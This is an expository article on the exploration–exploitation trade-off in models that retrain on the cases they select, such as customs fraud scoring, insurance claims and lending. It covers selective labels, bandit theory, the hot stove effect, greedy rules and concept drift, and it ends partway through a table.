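# Exploration and exploitation in models that retrain on the cases they select

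## A model that chooses which cases get labelled

Many organisations use a predictive model to decide which cases to examine more closely. A customs office scores incoming goods for likely fraud and sends the highest-scoring ones to its officers. Insurers rank claims similarly, and banks rank loan applicants. The organisation then learns the true outcome for the cases it picked, and for few others, and retrains the model on those outcomes. The model's scores therefore determine much of its later training data.

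An organisation in this position can choose its limited checks in two ways. *Exploitation* means checking the case the current model rates most valuable, such as the shipment with the highest fraud score. *Exploration* means checking a case mainly to learn its true label and improve the model, even if the case looks unpromising. An office that only exploits collects what its model estimates to be the most duty this week. But if the model is wrong about some kind of goods, the office may never open them and so never discover the error. If the office only explores, it gives up revenue it already knows how to collect. This conflict is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off, and it predates machine learning.

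### One turn of the loop

Customs inspection is a convenient example because every step is visible. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps formally to compare selection rules by simulation. Its notation, slightly shortened here, also fits most other settings.

Importers file declarations that state who is importing, what the goods are and what they cost. The declarations that arrive in week $t$ form a batch, $B_t$. A model trained on the data labelled so far, $X_t$, gives each item a score: an estimated probability of fraud, and perhaps an estimate of the extra duty that an inspection would bring in. The office can afford to inspect only a fraction $r_t$ of the batch, so a selection rule turns the scores into a selected set $S_t$, with $|S_t| = r_t\,|B_t|$. Officers open those items and record whether each was fraudulent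 and how much extra duty was due. These records are the labels. The office adds them to the training data,

$$X_{t+1} = X_t \cup S_t,$$

retrains the model, and starts again with the next week's batch. Written out from the beginning, the training data are

$$X_t = X_1 \cup S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{t-1},$$

where $X_1$ is whatever stock of inspection records the office had at the start. Apart from that stock, every example in $X_t$ is there because an earlier version of the system selected it. The rest of each batch goes through the port and leaves no label behind.

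Most customs offices inspect only a small part of their imports, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent according to Kim and colleagues, so nearly all imports go unlabelled. Suppose an office receives 10,000 declarations a week and inspects 2 per cent of them. It gains 200 labels a week and leaves 9,800 declarations unlabelled. After a year it has 10,400 labels for 520,000 declarations.

Some kinds of check cover a far smaller share of items. European Union customs authorities checked 387,588 of the nearly six billion items that entered in 2025 for compliance with product rules. That is 65 items per million, down from 203 in 2022, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, which draws on a European Commission report. These checks look for unsafe or non-compliant products rather than unpaid duty, so the rate is not directly comparable with the 1 to 5 per cent. The fall shows how quickly coverage can shrink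 when trade grows but inspectors' hours do not. Unchecked items may still break the rules. In a Commission campaign the same year, more than half of 20,000 toys and small electronic goods bought online from sellers outside the EU did so.

Kim and colleagues define the office's goal as finding the selection rule that maximises the sum of weekly results over many weeks, where each week's result is either the revenue or the share of inspected items that turn out to be fraudulent. The choice of $S_t$ affects this sum in two ways. It determines this week's result, and it supplies training data for every later model, which affects the results of all later weeks. A rule that always selects the highest-scoring items is based only on the first effect, so any benefit to later models is incidental.

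One simple remedy is to divide the budget. Part of $S_t$ goes to the items with the highest scores and the rest to items picked for what the model can learn from them. The *exploration share* is the fraction of the checking budget that goes to the second part. With 200 inspections a week and an exploration share of 10 per cent, officers would open 180 high-scoring items and 20 others. Items are divided by why the office picked them, but a single inspection can serve both purposes. For example, inspecting a suspicious crate from an unfamiliar importer may bring in duty and also provide useful training data.

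This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a model's outputs shape the data it is next trained on. In the simplest case, the model's choices affect which goods the office opens and labels, but not which goods arrive. Importers who notice what gets inspected may also change what they ship, in which case the model's choices affect which goods arrive as well.

### Three ways of getting labels

In ordinary supervised learning, a model learns from examples whose labels arrive regardless of what the model predicts. For example, every rain forecast can be checked, because it rains or stays dry whatever the forecast was. New data will therefore keep revealing where the model is badly wrong.

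In *active learning*, a model chooses which unlabelled cases to have labelled. Someone with a million unlabelled photographs and enough money to annotate a thousand would want to choose those that improve the model most. Typical methods favour photographs on which the model is uncertain, or a set of photographs that differ from one another. A label is worthwhile if the model learns from it, even if the photograph has no other value.

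A customs office has no such freedom, because its inspectors' hours come out of one budget and the finance ministry judges it by the duty it collects. Kim and colleagues complain that research on active learning mostly ignores these difficulties by treating annotation as separate from the organisation's daily work and evaluating models on a fixed test set while real trade keeps changing. When a customs model retrains on the items it selects, each inspection must both collect duty and provide useful training data, so time spent on items that would improve the model is unavailable for items likely to yield more duty.

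Such a process produces *selective labels*, which are outcomes known only for the cases that a decision-maker chose to check or accept. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but it had come up in medicine long before. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem that medical statisticians call verification bias. It arises when doctors send only some patients for the definitive test and then judge a diagnostic method by those patients alone. Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983.

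The standard example in machine learning is bail. A court may want to predict whether a defendant would miss the hearing or commit another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how earlier bail decisions hide these outcomes, because a defendant who stayed in jail had no chance to do either. Lending and admissions decisions hide outcomes in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the simplest formal version, in which the decision-maker scores each applicant and sees the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold.

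A customs office gets labels for the goods it distrusts, so it has little data on items that looked safe. A bank has the opposite gap because it gets labels for the applicants it trusts, which leaves it with little data on people who looked risky. Exploration in customs takes up an inspector's time and delays an importer, while in lending it means making a loan that may not be repaid.

### What a selection rule leaves open

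One way to compare rules is by *selection probability*, the chance that a given case is checked under the rule in use. If the office with 10,000 declarations and 200 inspections chooses entirely at random, each declaration has a selection probability of 2 per cent. If it inspects the 200 with the highest scores, the probability is 100 per cent for those and 0 for the rest. If it inspects the top 180 and draws 20 at random from the remaining 9,820, each of the remaining declarations has a probability of about 0.2 per cent.

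A selection probability of 0.2 per cent differs in kind from zero. How often a type of case appears in the training data depends on how often it arrives multiplied by its selection probability, so a type that makes up half of all arrivals will still be absent from the data if its selection probability is zero. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the worst case for an AI system in which a predictor decides which candidate interactions go ahead. The predictor scores a candidate too low, so the system never tries it and no outcome arrives to correct the score. If the probability of selection is small but positive, the correction comes eventually, though perhaps slowly.

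Statisticians call a method of estimation *consistent* if its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) applies this idea to the rule that selects cases. It studies insurers, who see fraud only in the claims they investigate. In its model, the probability of fraud depends on a claim's features through a set of unknown weights, $\theta$. The insurer starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each investigation. A selection rule is consistent if this distribution concentrates on the true $\theta$ as investigations accumulate.

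The insurer's average estimate of $\theta$ converges under any selection rule considered in the analysis. Consistency also requires that it converge to the true value, so the insurer cannot conclude that its estimates are correct just because they have stopped changing.

Consistency also assumes that the truth being estimated does not change. *Concept drift* is change over time in the cases that arrive or in how their features relate to the outcome. A port may begin to receive a product that did not exist when the office trained its first model, which changes the mix of cases. Or the goods may look the same while smugglers move to a route that used to be free of smuggling, which changes how the route relates to the outcome.

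An *outlier* is a case unlike those in the training data, such as the first shipment of a new product. The model's score for it is an extrapolation, unsupported by any similar past inspection, but to the inspector it looks like any other score. A single odd shipment may be a one-off or the beginning of drift, and the office can hardly tell which without a label.

### Three meanings of confirmation bias

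Kim and colleagues warn that a model that only exploits will suffer from "confirmation bias". Psychologists use the phrase for people's habit of looking for evidence that fits what they already believe and giving that evidence more weight. An officer who distrusts an importer may search that importer's crates more carefully and remember the finds better than the many clean crates.

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the phrase for models that train on their own guesses. When true labels are scarce, a developer can let the model label the unlabelled cases and then train the next version on those guesses as if they were correct. This provides plenty of training data, but if the model wrongly marks a kind of shipment as honest, the next version trains on that mistake and may repeat it with more confidence.

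Kim and colleagues instead mean a problem with which items are missing from the training data. In their customs loop, an officer has opened every item in that data, so the labels can all be correct. But if the model wrongly scores a kind of shipment as safe, no one opens such shipments, and the inspection that would expose the error never happens. Sorting shipments by score is enough to cause this, even if the model has no beliefs or motives.

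For models, *confirmation bias* means that errors persist because the model's own choices or labels keep out the data that would correct them. This definition covers both self-labelling and self-selection, but they need different fixes. Replacing guesses with true labels will help a model that has been learning from its own mistakes. But if an office's errors concern the crates it leaves shut, inspecting the same high-scoring crates more carefully will not correct them.

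### Early statements of the trade-off

William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, addressed this problem in medicine in 1933. Patients arrive one after another, and a doctor has two treatments whose success rates are unknown. The usual experiment gives each treatment to half the patients and compares the results at the end, so half of them get the worse treatment. Thompson proposed a method, now called Thompson sampling, that uses the results so far to calculate the probability that one treatment is better. That probability then sets the fraction of the next patients who receive that treatment. If seven of ten patients recovered on the first treatment and four of ten on the second, the probability that the first is better is roughly 90 per cent, assuming no initial preference between them. Most of the next patients would get the first treatment, but a few would still get the second in case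 the early results were misleading. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry quotes Thompson's hope of saving individuals "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

In *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Jacko (2019) identifies Thompson's paper as the first statement of what is now called the *bandit problem*, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the chosen option's result. Peter Whittle, who later worked on the problem, recalled that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. The mathematician Herbert Robbins formulated it again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. The name dates from 1956 and comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The problem is likened to that of a gambler who must find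 out which of several machines pays best while paying to play them.

The gambler's standard measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. If the best machine pays $\mu^*$ per play on average and the gambler wins $w_1, \dots, w_T$ over $T$ plays, the regret is the expected value of

$$T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t.$$

For a customs office, regret is the extra duty that the best possible selections would have brought in. The office cannot calculate this from its own records, because they don't include the duty owed on shipments that nobody inspected. The analogy with slot machines is also imperfect, because a gambler can play the same machine again but each shipment passes only once. An inspection therefore improves later selections only if the model applies what it learned to similar shipments.

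Medical researchers were slow to use bandit theory, although medicine had prompted it. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes two goals for a trial, learning (identifying the best treatment) and earning (treating the trial's own patients well). It reports that no actual trial had yet applied the theory. In 2019, Jacko described a growing number of trials with bandit-based designs, mainly in cancer.

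The trade-off also appears in control engineering, where the Soviet theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced *dual control* in 1960 for machines whose properties the controller does not fully know. Every control signal steers the machine and also reveals something about how it responds. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov's *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Feldbaum wanted a good signal to combine probing, to identify the system better, with caution, to keep it stable. Ordinary adaptive control adjusts to past observations, while dual control, as *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, also takes into account the future observations that the current action will make available.

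Control theorists still study this problem. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives an optimal controller for one class of linear systems with a single input. The controller adds a random term to its signal to learn about the system until it has enough data, then drops the term and acts as if its estimates were exact. It can safely stop experimenting because the system's dynamics stay the same, whereas a customs office can't be sure that next year's trade will follow the same patterns as this year's.

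## Why picking the highest scores can stop a model from learning

Suppose a customs office sorts some of its goods into two groups. It knows from long experience that 20 per cent of group A is fraudulent. Group B is new, and the office doesn't know that 40 per cent of it is fraudulent, so officers make four trial checks. Each check has a 0.6 chance of finding nothing, so the chance that all four find nothing is $0.6^4$, or about 13 per cent. If that happens, the office will estimate B's fraud rate at zero. If it always checks the group with the higher estimate, it will check only group A from then on and find fraud in one check out of five instead of two. The office won't see the loss in its records, because group A will keep yielding the 20 per cent it expects.

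The 13 per cent covers only the cases where the office abandons B straight after the trial. If one of the four checks finds fraud, the estimate is 25 per cent and officers continue with B. If the next two checks find no fraud, the estimate falls to about 17 per cent and they abandon B then. The chance that the office abandons B at any point, whether straight after the trial or later, is about 29 per cent. A trial of twenty checks would reduce that to about 4.5 per cent, but no finite trial would reduce it to zero.

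Now suppose that B's true rate is 10 per cent and one of the four trial checks happens to find fraud. The office then estimates B's rate at 25 per cent and keeps checking it. The new results pull the estimate down, and once it falls below 20 per cent the officers go back to A. The overestimate wastes some checks, but those checks also correct it. An underestimate isn't corrected this way, because officers stay away from the group.

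### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They showed that people and organisations can become cautious and resistant to change simply by repeating what has worked, although observers usually attribute this behaviour to character or culture. Anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and particularly against risky and novel ones.

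They also found that slower learning, less precise learning and poorer memory weaken the bias, since a learner who reacts less to a bad first result is more likely to try the option again. But such a learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when a learner samples a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it. For example, two offices might each check five cases from a group with a true fraud rate of 40 per cent. The first finds no fraud and estimates 0 per cent, while the second finds four frauds and estimates 80 per cent, so both are 40 points out. Because its estimate is low, the first office makes only five more checks. If it finds fraud at the true rate, it finds two cases and ends with an estimate of 20 per cent, still 20 points too low. The second office makes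 45 more checks, finds 18 frauds at the same rate, and ends at 44 per cent, only 4 points too high. Denrell also showed that most learners who update their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule will underestimate an option's value in such a setting, so the bias does not depend on faulty reasoning.

The full paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), lists evidence that people behave this way. Psychologists have used the effect to explain risk-taking in experiments and why people underrate the trustworthiness of others, and finance researchers have found it in field data on company executives. It can also distort online reviews, because if shoppers avoid badly reviewed products, there are few new buyers to contradict an unfair review. A 2020 experiment by Harris and colleagues, which *The road not taken* follows up, also indicated that people who keep choosing what seems best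 can hold on to false beliefs, though only under certain conditions.

### What checked cases can reveal about unchecked ones

A predictive model scores individual cases by their features, so it may be able to learn about group B from checks on group A, depending on what the selective labels contain. Let $X$ be a case's features, let $Y = 1$ if it is fraudulent, and let $D = 1$ if someone checked it. The office wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that a case with these features is fraudulent. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on checked cases instead estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of fraud among cases with these features that someone decided to check.

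The two quantities can differ when people select on information that the data leave out. An officer may open a crate because the driver seems nervous, so among crates with identical paperwork, the opened ones are more likely to be fraudulent than the rest. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a judge may notice things about a defendant that no database records. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on everyone. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still describes this as the core problem in judging whether an AI system would improve on human decisions.

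This difficulty disappears if the model alone selects the cases, because it uses only recorded features. If the office checks some cases of a given type, those cases fairly represent the type. But $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$ is undefined for types that the office never checks. Standard corrections for biased samples, such as reweighting, assume that every case had some chance of entering the data (the *positivity assumption*). De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so a court's data may contain no outcomes for them. A model will still score such a defendant, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

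De-Arteaga and colleagues used records of 47,305 children from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County to test how badly extrapolation can fail. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate. In a simulation, workers investigated only the reports that the real workers had been almost certain to pursue, and were right to dismiss all the others. A model trained on the investigated reports did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the problem. With the real workers' decisions, extrapolation worked much better, and the model mostly gave low scores to the reports that workers had confidently dismissed. Scores for cases without labels are therefore unsupported, but they may still be accurate.

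### Cut-offs that retraining does not correct

An organisation might hope that repeated retraining would gradually extend a model's knowledge to the cases it used to pass over. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, examined this hope for decisions such as lending. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that a bank lends to an applicant with features $x$, and let $c$ be the repayment rate at which it breaks even. The value of a lending rule is

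$$u(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,a(x)\,\big(P(Y=1 \mid x) - c\big)\big],$$

where $Y = 1$ now means that the applicant repays. A bank that knew the true repayment probabilities would lend to everyone at or above $c$ and to no one else. In practice it has only a model's estimates, and the data for the next model come from the distribution

$$P_a(x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\,a(x)\,P(x).$$

Wherever $a(x)$ is zero, the bank collects nothing.

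Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using real data on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. The bank wants at least 70 per cent of its loans repaid, but doesn't know what score corresponds to that. It first lends only to applicants above a cautious cut-off, fits a logistic regression to their repayment records, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 70 per cent. The researchers repeated this for starting cut-offs between 500 and 800, drawing 10,000 scores each time, and tested the resulting rules on a million simulated applicants. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more produced essentially useless rules, while some lower ones produced nearly optimal rules. More data would not have helped the banks that started with high cut-offs, since it would also have come only from high-scoring borrowers.

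This is the hot stove effect again. A bank that starts too leniently sees defaults and learns where to draw the line. One that starts too strictly gets no record of the good borrowers it turned away. The theorem that Kilbertus and colleagues prove about retraining accordingly concerns a bank whose first rule is stricter than the best one. They call an update *non-exploring* if nobody whom the old rule would have refused gets a loan under the new one. If the update at step $t$ is non-exploring with probability at least $1 - \delta_t$, then the probability that the bank has still not found the best rule by step $T$ is more than

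$$1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta_t.$$

If every update is certain to be non-exploring, the bank never finds it.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real updates are non-exploring. Kilbertus and colleagues point to learning methods that change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If such a model fits its data perfectly, it does not change, and the refused applicants stay refused. Most real data are noisier, so retraining may shift the scores of all sorts of cases, including some that earlier versions rejected, and a few of these may rise above the cut-off by accident. The theorem shows that retraining cannot be relied on to correct a strict cut-off, though some retrained models may not get stuck.

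Their remedy is an *exploring* policy, which gives every type of applicant some positive chance of acceptance. Tossing a coin for every decision would meet this condition, but it would be ruinous for a bank and unacceptable for a court. A bank can instead approve every applicant it trusts and give each of the others a chance of $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the value of this kind of policy can come as close as desired to that of the best policy. The choice need not be random, since a bank could also accept every $n$th applicant it would otherwise refuse.

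### When it pays to give up

An office that abandons a promising group has not necessarily made a bad decision, because further checks cost something too. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when a decision-maker should stop accepting members of a single group whose success rate $p$ is unknown. Each acceptance earns 1 for a success, less a cost $c$, and reveals one label. Each refusal earns nothing and reveals nothing. Rewards lose value with delay, by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per case. If $\hat p$ is the estimated success rate after $n$ observations, the value of acting optimally from then on is

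$$V(n,\hat p) = \max\Big\{0,\;\; \hat p - c + \gamma\Big[\hat p\,V\big(n{+}1, \tfrac{n\hat p+1}{n+1}\big) + (1-\hat p)\,V\big(n{+}1, \tfrac{n\hat p}{n+1}\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The zero is the value of stopping. The term $\hat p - c$ is the expected gain from the next case, and the square brackets contain the value of deciding later with one more label. A rule that always picks the higher estimate uses only $\hat p - c$. The optimal rule accepts some cases at an expected loss because their labels inform later decisions. It becomes stricter as observations accumulate, because each new label adds less information.

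In the customs example, $c$ is 0.2, the average number of frauds that a check on group A would have found. Suppose the office considered every fraud rate for B equally likely before the trial. After four clean checks, Bayes' rule puts B's expected rate at one in six. Another check on B would therefore find about 0.03 fewer frauds on average than a check on A, and the expected loss over twenty more checks would still be less than one fraud. With $\gamma = 0.99$, learning B's exact rate would add about 4.4 frauds to the discounted total of future finds. So the office should keep checking B, though a rule that compares estimates would already have stopped.

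If the results stay bad, Wei's rule eventually stops accepting anyone from the group permanently, at some risk of being wrong about the group. If future rewards count as much as present ones and the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average, the best policies keep a positive chance of acceptance however bad the record is, because the loss from occasional checks averages out to zero. Both results assume that $p$ never changes, which favours stopping.

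### Correct updating on cases that do not vary

The office in the two-group example gets no data on B. Revelas and colleagues show for insurance claims that a model can also fail to learn when every check produces a new label and the insurer or office processes the labels correctly.

They first settle whether an insurer needs a special version of Bayes' rule because its model chose the claims. As before, $\theta$ stands for the unknown weights on a claim's features. Let $q_i(\theta)$ be the insurer's beliefs about them after $i$ investigations. The probability that the insurer next selects claim $x$ and observes outcome $y$ is

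$$p(x, y \mid \text{past}, \theta) = p(x \mid \text{past})\; p(y \mid x, \theta).$$

The first factor describes the selection. It depends on earlier results but not on the true $\theta$, so it is the same for every candidate value of $\theta$ and cancels out of Bayes' rule. What remains is

$$q_{i+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, \theta)\; q_i(\theta),$$

exactly as if the insurer had drawn its claims at random. The same cancellation applies to maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. The insurer can use ordinary software without modification, as long as no investigator selects claims on a hunch that the data leave out.

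Correct updating still cannot supply information that the selected claims lack. Revelas and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which each claim has two features between 0 and 1. The probability of fraud is

$$g(\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2), \qquad g(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The true weights are $(1, 1)$, and the insurer's initial beliefs centre on $(2, 1)$. At each step, the insurer investigates the claim it considers most likely to be fraudulent. The experiment had 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each.

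The insurer selected the same claim, $(1, 1)$, every time, because with positive weights the claim with both features at their maximum always has the highest score. Its fraud probability is $g(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$, so the insurer can learn the sum of the weights from the outcomes, but not how the sum divides between them. Weights of $(1, 1)$, $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(2, 0)$ all predict fraud in 88 per cent of such claims. The likelihood is flat along the line $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$, and where the insurer's estimate ends up on that line depends on its starting beliefs.

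Here those beliefs pull the estimate towards roughly $(1.5, 0.5)$, the point on the line nearest to where it began. The insurer would give a claim with only the first feature an 82 per cent chance of fraud and a claim with only the second 62 per cent, though the true figure for both is 73 per cent. It would still predict the outcomes of its own investigations almost perfectly, so an auditor who compared its predictions with those outcomes would find nothing wrong.

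Revelas and colleagues trace the failure to the matrix

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top},$$

which records how much the selected claims vary and in which directions. If every claim is $(1, 1)$, all four entries are 1 and the matrix has no inverse, which means that at least one combination of weights leaves no trace in the data. They conjecture that a selection rule is consistent if this matrix settles down to a fixed limit that does have an inverse. They have not proved it. The usual proofs need observations that are sufficiently independent of one another, and here each selection depends on all the earlier results.

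The proposed remedy is to select claims at random, with probabilities proportional to predicted risk. A claim with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to be selected as one with 0.4, and every claim has some chance. In the simulation, this rule chose claims of varied kinds, centred on about $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its estimates converged on the true weights. Again, there is no proof that it always does so. The simulation also gave the insurer the correct formula for fraud and a perfect example of any kind of claim whenever it wanted one.

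The rule also wastes investigations when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 claims have a 50 per cent risk and 9,900 have a 1 per cent risk. The risky claims' scores add up to 50 and the others' to 99, so about two-thirds of investigations would go to claims that are almost certainly honest. An insurer with such a portfolio might prefer to investigate mostly the highest-scoring claims and choose a small share at random.

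### Wrong models that fit every result

Economists had found the same kind of trap in pricing. A shop wants to find the price that brings in the most revenue, so it fits a straight line to its past prices and sales. Suppose it really sells $100 - 5p$ items at price $p$, but believes it sells $120 - 7.5p$. The best price is 10, which brings in 500, but the shop calculates that it is 8, where it expects to sell 60 items. It charges 8 and does sell 60, because the two lines cross at that price. The sales match its forecast, so it has no reason to change the price and keeps earning 480. Researchers call this an *uninformative price*. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) describes several proofs that a seller who always charges the price that looks best has a positive chance of settling on an uninformative one.

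Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turned such examples into a general theory. A *greedy* rule is one that only exploits. It fits a model to the results so far, takes the option that the model rates best, and repeats. The theory covers any problem in which the decision-maker has a list of possible worlds, one of which is true. Let $f^*(a)$ be the true average reward of option $a$, and let $a^*$ be the best option. A *decoy* is another possible world $f_d$, with a different best option $a_d$, such that

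$$f_d(a_d) = f^*(a_d) < f^*(a^*).$$

Someone who believes in the decoy will choose $a_d$, get exactly the reward they expected, and never learn that $a^*$ is better. In the pricing example, the mistaken demand line is a decoy.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that whether the greedy rule succeeds or fails depends entirely on whether a decoy exists. If none exists, the rule's regret grows only with the logarithm of time, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. If one exists, and the rule starts with a single trial of each option, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's option for ever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

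The customs example has many decoys, since any world in which B's rate is below 20 per cent is one. But if the office knew that the two rates add up to 60 per cent, it could check A and work out that B's rate is 40 per cent, which would leave no decoys. Greedy rules can thus succeed when results from one option reveal enough about the others. Slivkins and colleagues stress that almost any sensible method finds these problems easy, so success on them owes little to the rule being greedy.

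They then looked for decoys in the kinds of problem that researchers study most. When the same options are available every time, almost every such problem has one, whether rewards follow a straight line, a polynomial, or only the rule that similar options have similar rewards. The theorem doesn't imply that getting stuck is likely, because the guaranteed probability can be tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows. It also assumes that the true world is on the decision-maker's list, while a real fraud model is at best an approximation.

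### Variety in the cases that arrive

The results so far mostly concern options that stay the same, but customs offices and insurers face new cases every day. In a *contextual bandit* problem, the decision-maker sees the features of each case before choosing what to do with it. Bastani and colleagues found that a greedy rule can learn in this setting without deliberate exploration.

Their main theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as two treatments. Option $i$ has unknown weights $\beta_i$, and its average result for a patient with features $x$ is $x^{\top}\beta_i$. The greedy doctor gives each patient the treatment with the higher estimated result. If the doctor underrates treatment 1 but patients vary enough, it will still look better for some of them, and their results will correct the estimate.

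Bastani and colleagues call the required variety *covariate diversity*. It holds if there is some $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0 .$$

The matrix is similar to the one that Revelas and colleagues use, but it includes only the patients on one side of a dividing line. The doctor's current estimates determine such a line, and patients on one side get treatment 1 while the rest get treatment 2. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures variation in the direction in which the patients vary least. The condition therefore requires that wherever the line falls, the patients on each side still vary in every direction. Both sets of estimates then converge to the true values, and regret grows with the logarithm of the number of patients. Goldenshluger and Zeevi showed earlier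 that no rule can make regret grow more slowly.

Bastani and colleagues also cite Bietti and colleagues, who tested bandit methods on 524 public datasets from fields including medicine and language. The greedy rule did better than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400 of them. The datasets were fixed, so the test provides little evidence about drift, but it does show that exploration often loses more reward than it gains.

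The insurance simulation does not meet the theorem's condition, so the two results do not conflict. Both features of a claim lie between 0 and 1, so if $u$ is $(-1, -1)$, only a claim with both features at zero falls on its positive side, and the expectation is zero. The condition also fails for any model with a constant term, which represents the level of risk common to all cases. An error in that term can make one option look worse for everybody, so that nobody receives it. The cautious bank has this problem if its model underrates all the applicants below its cut-off.

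A customs office is somewhat better placed to learn than a bank, because it spends its whole inspection budget every week and always gets some labels. Its highest-scoring shipments also differ from week to week, whereas the simulated insurer could investigate the same claim a thousand times. If the model has the right form and those shipments vary in all their features, its estimates may still converge, although the top 2 per cent of a batch is a narrow range to learn from. Slivkins and colleagues confirm that when rewards are linear, very slight variation can be enough in principle. But the known bounds on regret grow as the variation shrinks, so an office might wait a long time to benefit.

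Linearity matters because it lets a model apply what it learns from one kind of case to very different kinds. Slivkins and colleagues also studied contextual problems where the only assumption is that similar cases have similar results, and found that almost all of them have decoys, even when arrivals are varied. Many fraud models are flexible in roughly this way, so they will learn little about chemicals from an inspection of shoes.

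An organisation may not know which situation it is in, so Bastani and colleagues designed a method called Greedy-First, which starts without exploring. It keeps checking whether the cases given to each option have been varied enough for the option's estimates to improve at the best possible rate, and switches to a standard exploring rule if they haven't. In simulations, Greedy-First did better than methods that explore from the start, even where covariate diversity did not hold.

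Inspecting a wide variety of goods does not help a model learn about a feature that appears only in goods nobody inspects. Slivkins and colleagues construct a linear problem in which one option has a weight that affects no other option. Only choosing that option can reveal the weight, so a greedy rule that starts with too low an estimate may never choose it. Customs models often contain such features, for example an indicator for each importer. If a model wrongly treats one importer as safe, inspecting thousands of shipments from other importers will not correct that importer's weight.

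## Why drift and outliers go unseen by a model trained on old labels

The weights in a fraud model can be right when the office trains it and wrong a year later, because trade changes. Let $P_t(x, y)$ be the probability that a case arriving in week $t$ has features $x$ and outcome $y$. It is the product of two factors:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\; P_t(y \mid x).$$

Concept drift can change $P_t(x)$, the distribution of cases that arrive, or $P_t(y \mid x)$, the probability that a case with given features is fraudulent. *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses the common terms *virtual drift* for a change in $P_t(x)$ alone and *real drift* for a change in $P_t(y \mid x)$.

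Virtual drift harms a model only if its formula is wrong for some kinds of goods, which is usually true of a model trained on selected cases. If furniture used to be rare and officers never opened it, the model's scores for furniture were always guesses, and the errors start to cost money when furniture becomes common.

Drift also varies in speed. It is sudden if it happens at once, for example on the day a new tariff takes effect. In gradual drift, old and new patterns overlap for a while, as when importers switch one by one to a new carrier. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe this as a mixture of an old distribution $P_A$ and a new one $P_B$,

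$$P_t = (1 - s_t)\,P_A + s_t\,P_B,$$

where $s_t$ rises from 0 to 1. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when an importer understates values by a little more each month. In recurring drift an old pattern returns, like the toys that arrive before Christmas. A change may affect all goods or only a small group of them, and an office that checks 2 per cent of its imports can easily miss one that affects a small group.

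### A new route among the unchecked parcels

Suppose an office receives 1,000 parcels a week and can check 100. A known route supplies 100 parcels, 60 per cent of them fraudulent, and the other 900 are honest. The model ranks the known route highest, so officers check all its parcels and catch every fraud. Then a new route opens and supplies 100 of the other 900 parcels, 90 per cent of them fraudulent. The model has no labels from this route and ranks it below the known one.

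| | Before | After | Can the office calculate it from its checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent parcels arriving | 60 | 150 | No |
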